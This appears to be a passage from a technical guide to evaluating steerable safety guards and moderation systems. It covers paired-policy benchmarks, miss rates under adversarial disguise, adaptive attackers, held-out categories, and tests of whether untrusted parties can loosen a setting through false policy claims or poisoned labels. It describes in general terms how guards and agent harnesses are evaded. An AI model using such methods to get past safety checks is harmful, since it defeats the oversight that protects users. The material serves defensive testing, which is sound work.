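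Separate labels for a strict and a loose setting sort the items into three groups.

| Item | Correct verdict, strict | Correct verdict, loose | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited by both settings | Block | Block | Finding misses that loosening causes |
| Prohibited only by the strict setting | Block | Allow | Checking that verdicts follow the setting |
| Permitted by both settings | Allow | Allow | Measuring over-blocking |

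Relabelling everything for each setting is expensive. Song and colleagues reduced the cost by separating facts from verdicts. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical context, and the majority answer was stored. A short program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. A tester could do the same for the story about a duel. They would record once that it contains blood and a severed hand, then apply the rules of the children's product, the game studio and the adult fiction site to get three labels.

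This only works if the record includes every fact that a policy depends on. A record that notes "violence" but not severed limbs can't give the right label for the studio. A mistake in a recorded fact can also affect the labels under every policy that uses it. People who judged a sample of Song and colleagues' items without seeing the labels agreed with 88% of the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other, so small differences between very accurate guards would mean little.

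Written rules need careful reading even when the facts are clear. AdaGuard, by Feng and colleagues, points out that a ban on attempting an action and a ban on completing it lead to different verdicts on the same failed attempt. SafePyramid, by Zhang and colleagues, gives an example in which an exception waives a privacy rule when the user faces a deadline. The exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it violates the exception itself. An annotator who stopped reading after seeing that the exception applied would label the conversation wrongly.

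### The paired test on images

An item whose correct verdict changes with the setting is the most direct test of steerability. Song and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 such test cases from 265 images and 28 policies. For each image and category of risk, they formed every pair of cases in which the correct verdicts differ. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it blocks the image under one policy and allows it under the other:

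score for one image and category = pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs

The Policy Shift Score is the average of these scores, so every image counts equally, no matter how many policies it has. The first two rows of the table below show invented guards for comparison, and the scores in the other rows are averages over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Guard | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
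| Blocks everything | 66.7 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never gets both halves of a pair right. All six existing specialised guards in the comparison scored below 11 on this measure, far worse than random guessing. A guard can score that low only if it usually gives the same verdict under both policies. For example, it may recognise a weapon but ignore what the policy says about weapons.

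PolicyShiftGuard did better largely because of how Song and colleagues trained it. They showed the model the same image under two policies, one that blocks the image and one that permits it, and penalised the model unless it scored the image as clearly more unsafe under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, the larger model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

The Policy Shift Score can hide failures, though. The larger model's accuracy fell from 86.3% on policies it had seen in training to 69.9% on unseen ones, and it was only 15.3% on privacy cases. The likely cause is an identity-check policy that reverses the usual logic by blocking any image without an identity document or bank card. Nearly all of the privacy cases call for blocking, so they form few pairs with opposite verdicts and barely affect the score. A builder should therefore also report error rates for each setting.

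These results are for images, with policies written in English, and text guards may do better or worse. Song and colleagues also report no test against disguised content. The closest result for text is the rule-removal test in the LPG paper, where DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases.

### Measuring the extra cost of loosening

Suppose a builder collects a large pool of texts that both the strict and the loose setting prohibit. The builder draws 500 texts at random for each of four cells, has people disguise the texts in two of the cells, and counts how many texts the system allows in each cell.

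| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 of 500 (4%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 5 points |
| Loose | 60 of 500 (12%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | 19 points |

The attack adds 5 points to the miss rate under the strict setting and 19 under the loose one. The extra cost of loosening is the difference:

(31 − 12) − (9 − 4) = 14 points

Loosening also raises the miss rate on ordinary texts by 8 points, which a test with ordinary content would reveal. The builder can find the other 14 points only by attacking the system under both settings, so they are a good measure of the trade-off between steerability and robustness.

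If the four cells are independent, the standard error is:

√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 500] = 0.030

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, so the extra loss is probably between 8 and 20 points. With 100 texts in each cell, the interval would extend about 13 points either way, and the result would be barely distinguishable from zero.

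A builder can label fewer texts by using the same 500 in all four cells. The estimate is calculated in the same way, but the cells are no longer independent, so the interval has to be calculated from the differences for each text and will usually be narrower. Reusing a few methods of disguise widens the interval, because texts disguised in the same way tend to succeed or fail together. In CourtGuard's adversarial test, Suleymanov and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 caught 87.5% of the harmful responses from one attack method, 50% from another and none from a third. The groups may be small, but an average over them would depend heavily on which methods the tester included.

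The harm from an attack depends on how many hostile texts get through. Out of 1,000 hostile texts, the attack gets an extra 50 past the strict setting and an extra 190 past the loose one. The settings are nearly equally robust in relative terms, since the attack multiplies the miss rate by about 2.3 under the strict setting and 2.6 under the loose one. A builder should still publish all four miss rates, because a system that misses 70% of hostile texts under both settings could show no difference between them in how many extra texts the attack gets through.

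Both settings prohibit every text in the table, which makes the comparison fair. If a builder tested each setting on its own violations, the loose setting would face mainly severe texts, which are harder to disguise, and would look more robust than it is. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of safety tests based on written policies, reports that guards resisted attacks better in the more severe categories of risk. Its attack tests used only examples that five guards had all blocked in plain form. Attacks then got more than 60% of them past two of the guards on average, and more than 90% past a third guard.

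The subtraction also removes some labelling mistakes. If annotators marked a text as a violation but the loose setting actually permits it, a good guard will allow both the plain and the disguised version. The mistake then raises both miss rates equally, so it doesn't affect the 19-point difference.

A builder should count floor violations separately. Suppose 20 of the 500 texts in the last cell violate the floor and the system allows five of them. Those five add only one percentage point to the 31%, yet they are a quarter of the most serious texts. The builder should report this result as 5 of 20, give a separate count for each setting, and collect many more than 20 such texts.

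Permitted texts should go through the same four cells, including harmless texts disguised in the same ways. Otherwise a guard could appear robust by blocking anything that looks disguised.

Goyal and Daumé's activation steering experiments come closest to providing real numbers for this table. Their results for Gemma 2 2B imply that steering reduces safety by 14 to 20 points more on jailbreaks than on openly harmful requests, although the two tests may not have used the same requests.

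### Letting the attacker adapt

Testing with a fixed set of hostile texts understates the risk, because a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

Texts written to fool a steerable system's strict setting may not exploit anything that the loose setting newly permits. If the game studio's rules allow fight scenes, an attacker can try to make prohibited material resemble one, but nobody attacking the children's product would have reason to. Testers should therefore develop attacks separately against each setting, with the same number of attempts and the same information. If they reuse attacks from the strict setting on the loose one, they will probably underestimate how much loosening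 the rules helps attackers.

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Their system protects AI agents with a harness, a layer of written policy and code that checks the agent's actions. They froze the harness for one model, GLM-5.2, and let an automated attacker revise its attack text after seeing the agent's earlier actions and whether the attack had worked. Attack success rose from 10.7% to 17.9% over sixteen attempts at each task.

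If every attempt had an independent 10.7% chance of success, at least one of sixteen attempts would succeed on about 84% of tasks. The much lower figure suggests that the harness reliably stopped this attacker on most tasks and was vulnerable on a few. Another attacker might succeed on more, and the result covers one harness for an agent, so a moderation system could behave differently. It does show that testers can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts using the success rate of a single attempt, so they should report cumulative success after, say, one, four and sixteen attempts under each setting.

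Builders should also state what the attacker could see. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker received details of each system's internal decisions after every attempt. Attack success rose for every comparison system. The attacker found no way past the paper's own design, which checks safety at several stages, though a longer search might have found one. Most users of a moderation system see only whether it blocked them, so a builder can start by giving the attacker that level of access, then repeat the test as if scores or policy text had leaked.

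### Testing on unfamiliar content

Bhatti and Vaddina studied how safety evaluations of routers go wrong when conditions change. A router sends each request to one of several models. Researchers often compare a router with the best single model, and some choose that model using the test results. No operator could do this in advance, so the comparison is unfairly hard on the router.

On HELM Safety, a collection of harmful requests, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the size of this advantage as a difference in harm, the share of requests that led to harmful output. When they divided the requests at random into training and test sets, choosing the model in hindsight lowered harm by 0.003 to 0.030, depending on how many models were available. When they kept whole categories of request out of the training set, the advantage grew to between 0.045 and 0.113. (The "false floor"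 is this unrealistically low level of harm, which has nothing to do with prohibitions that no setting can relax.)

An operator who uses the test items to pick a threshold or steering strength gains a similar unfair advantage. The final test should reserve whole categories of content as well as kinds of attack, because a system can learn to recognise familiar categories. The router's predictions of harm had an AUROC of 0.86 on a random split but only 0.65 on new categories. AUROC is the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

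The size of the problem varies. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven collections of safety tests, and only three met their preregistered criterion. On HELM Safety with two models to choose from, the extra advantage under changed conditions fell from 0.041 to 0.011 when they removed copyright requests. A builder should therefore hold out each category in turn to check whether the result depends on one of them.

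In EvoSafeHarness, Li and colleagues found a related problem in defences tuned on test tasks. Their method normally includes a reviewer model that rejects rules tied to superficial details, such as a particular file name. Without the reviewer, the defences did at least as well on the tasks used for tuning but averaged 19.5 points lower on new tasks. A moderation policy could overfit in the same way if an operator keeps adding exceptions and examples until it passes a fixed test.

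### Attempts to change the setting

In the steps so far, only the tester could change the setting. In the last step, the tester gives each untrusted party the access it would have in deployment and checks whether that party can loosen the setting. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers can't modify the harness or its policy, so their adaptive test doesn't cover this step.

When a threshold or weights are stored on a server, much of the testing is ordinary software testing. The tester sends requests that carry a looser setting and confirms that the server ignores the setting. A customer who is permitted only to tighten moderation should get an error when trying to loosen it.

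With a written policy, the stored text may stay the same while the guard behaves as if someone had changed it. Here the tester can use items that the strict setting prohibits and the loose one permits. With the strict policy in force, the tester adds a false claim to each item that a looser policy applies, and counts how many previously blocked items the guard now allows. Added text can change a verdict for other reasons, so the tester should also add irrelevant text of similar length and subtract the effect:

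excess unblocking = share unblocked by the false claim − share unblocked by irrelevant text

If labels determine the setting, a test group can submit coordinated false labels to a copy of the system. The builder then refits the setting and runs the four cells again. Repeating this with more false labels each time shows how many it takes to unblock a category.

A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some uncertainty about the success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts. The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. A patient attacker may need only one success if it changes the setting for everyone, so any successful change to a shared setting should count as a failure that the builder must fix before launch, however low the success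 rate.

### What to log and when to retest

For each verdict, the log should record the model version, the exact setting in force, which check blocked the text, if any, and any score or rule behind the decision. For each change of setting, it should record who made it, through which route, and the old value. It should also include rejected attempts to change a setting, since a run of them may be the first sign of hostile steering. The messages themselves can be sensitive, so an operator may prefer to keep only a sample of them, with limited access and a fixed deletion date.

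Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change was harmless. In the LPG paper, Li and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-3B, a small guard model that reasons before answering, with reordered rules. Its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but its verdicts on individual items were only 66% consistent across the different orders. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the changed verdicts. Comparing verdicts one by one on a fixed set of items is a better test.

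| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Over-blocking |
| Looser threshold, new permission or stronger steering towards compliance | All four cells, with new adaptive attacks |
| Reworded or reordered policy | Each verdict on the fixed set, ordinary and adversarial |
| New route for changing the setting | Unauthorised attempts |
| New guard or answering model | Everything, including the floor |
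| Newly discovered kind of attack | Adversarial cells for every setting in use |

These tests should be run before the change goes live. A second check on a sample of real traffic, perhaps after a week, can reveal content missing from the test set. For a small edit, the item-by-item comparison may take only minutes, so customers could still change their rules in an afternoon.

### What the main papers tested

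The main papers on steerable systems each cover part of this procedure. Of the work in the table, only Goyal and Daumé's study compares results on hostile content before and after loosening a setting.

| System or method | Ordinary content under different settings | Hostile content | Unauthorised change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst | Only in a later study, which predicted ratings | Yes, with one set of weights | No |
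| FlexGuard | Yes, three levels of strictness | Some, with no separate result | No |
| DynaGuard | Yes, a policy for each dialogue | Some, with no separate result | No |
| LPG | Yes, including removed and reordered rules | Some, in public benchmarks | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes, several policies at once | Only in chat | Only a related test in chat |
| CourtGuard | Yes, two sets of rules | Yes, with one set of rules | No |
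| CoSAlign | Yes, several configurations | No jailbreaks | No |
| Activation steering (Goyal and Daumé) | Yes, before and after steering | Yes, before and after steering | No |
| PolicyShiftGuard (images) | Yes, 28 policies | None reported | None reported |
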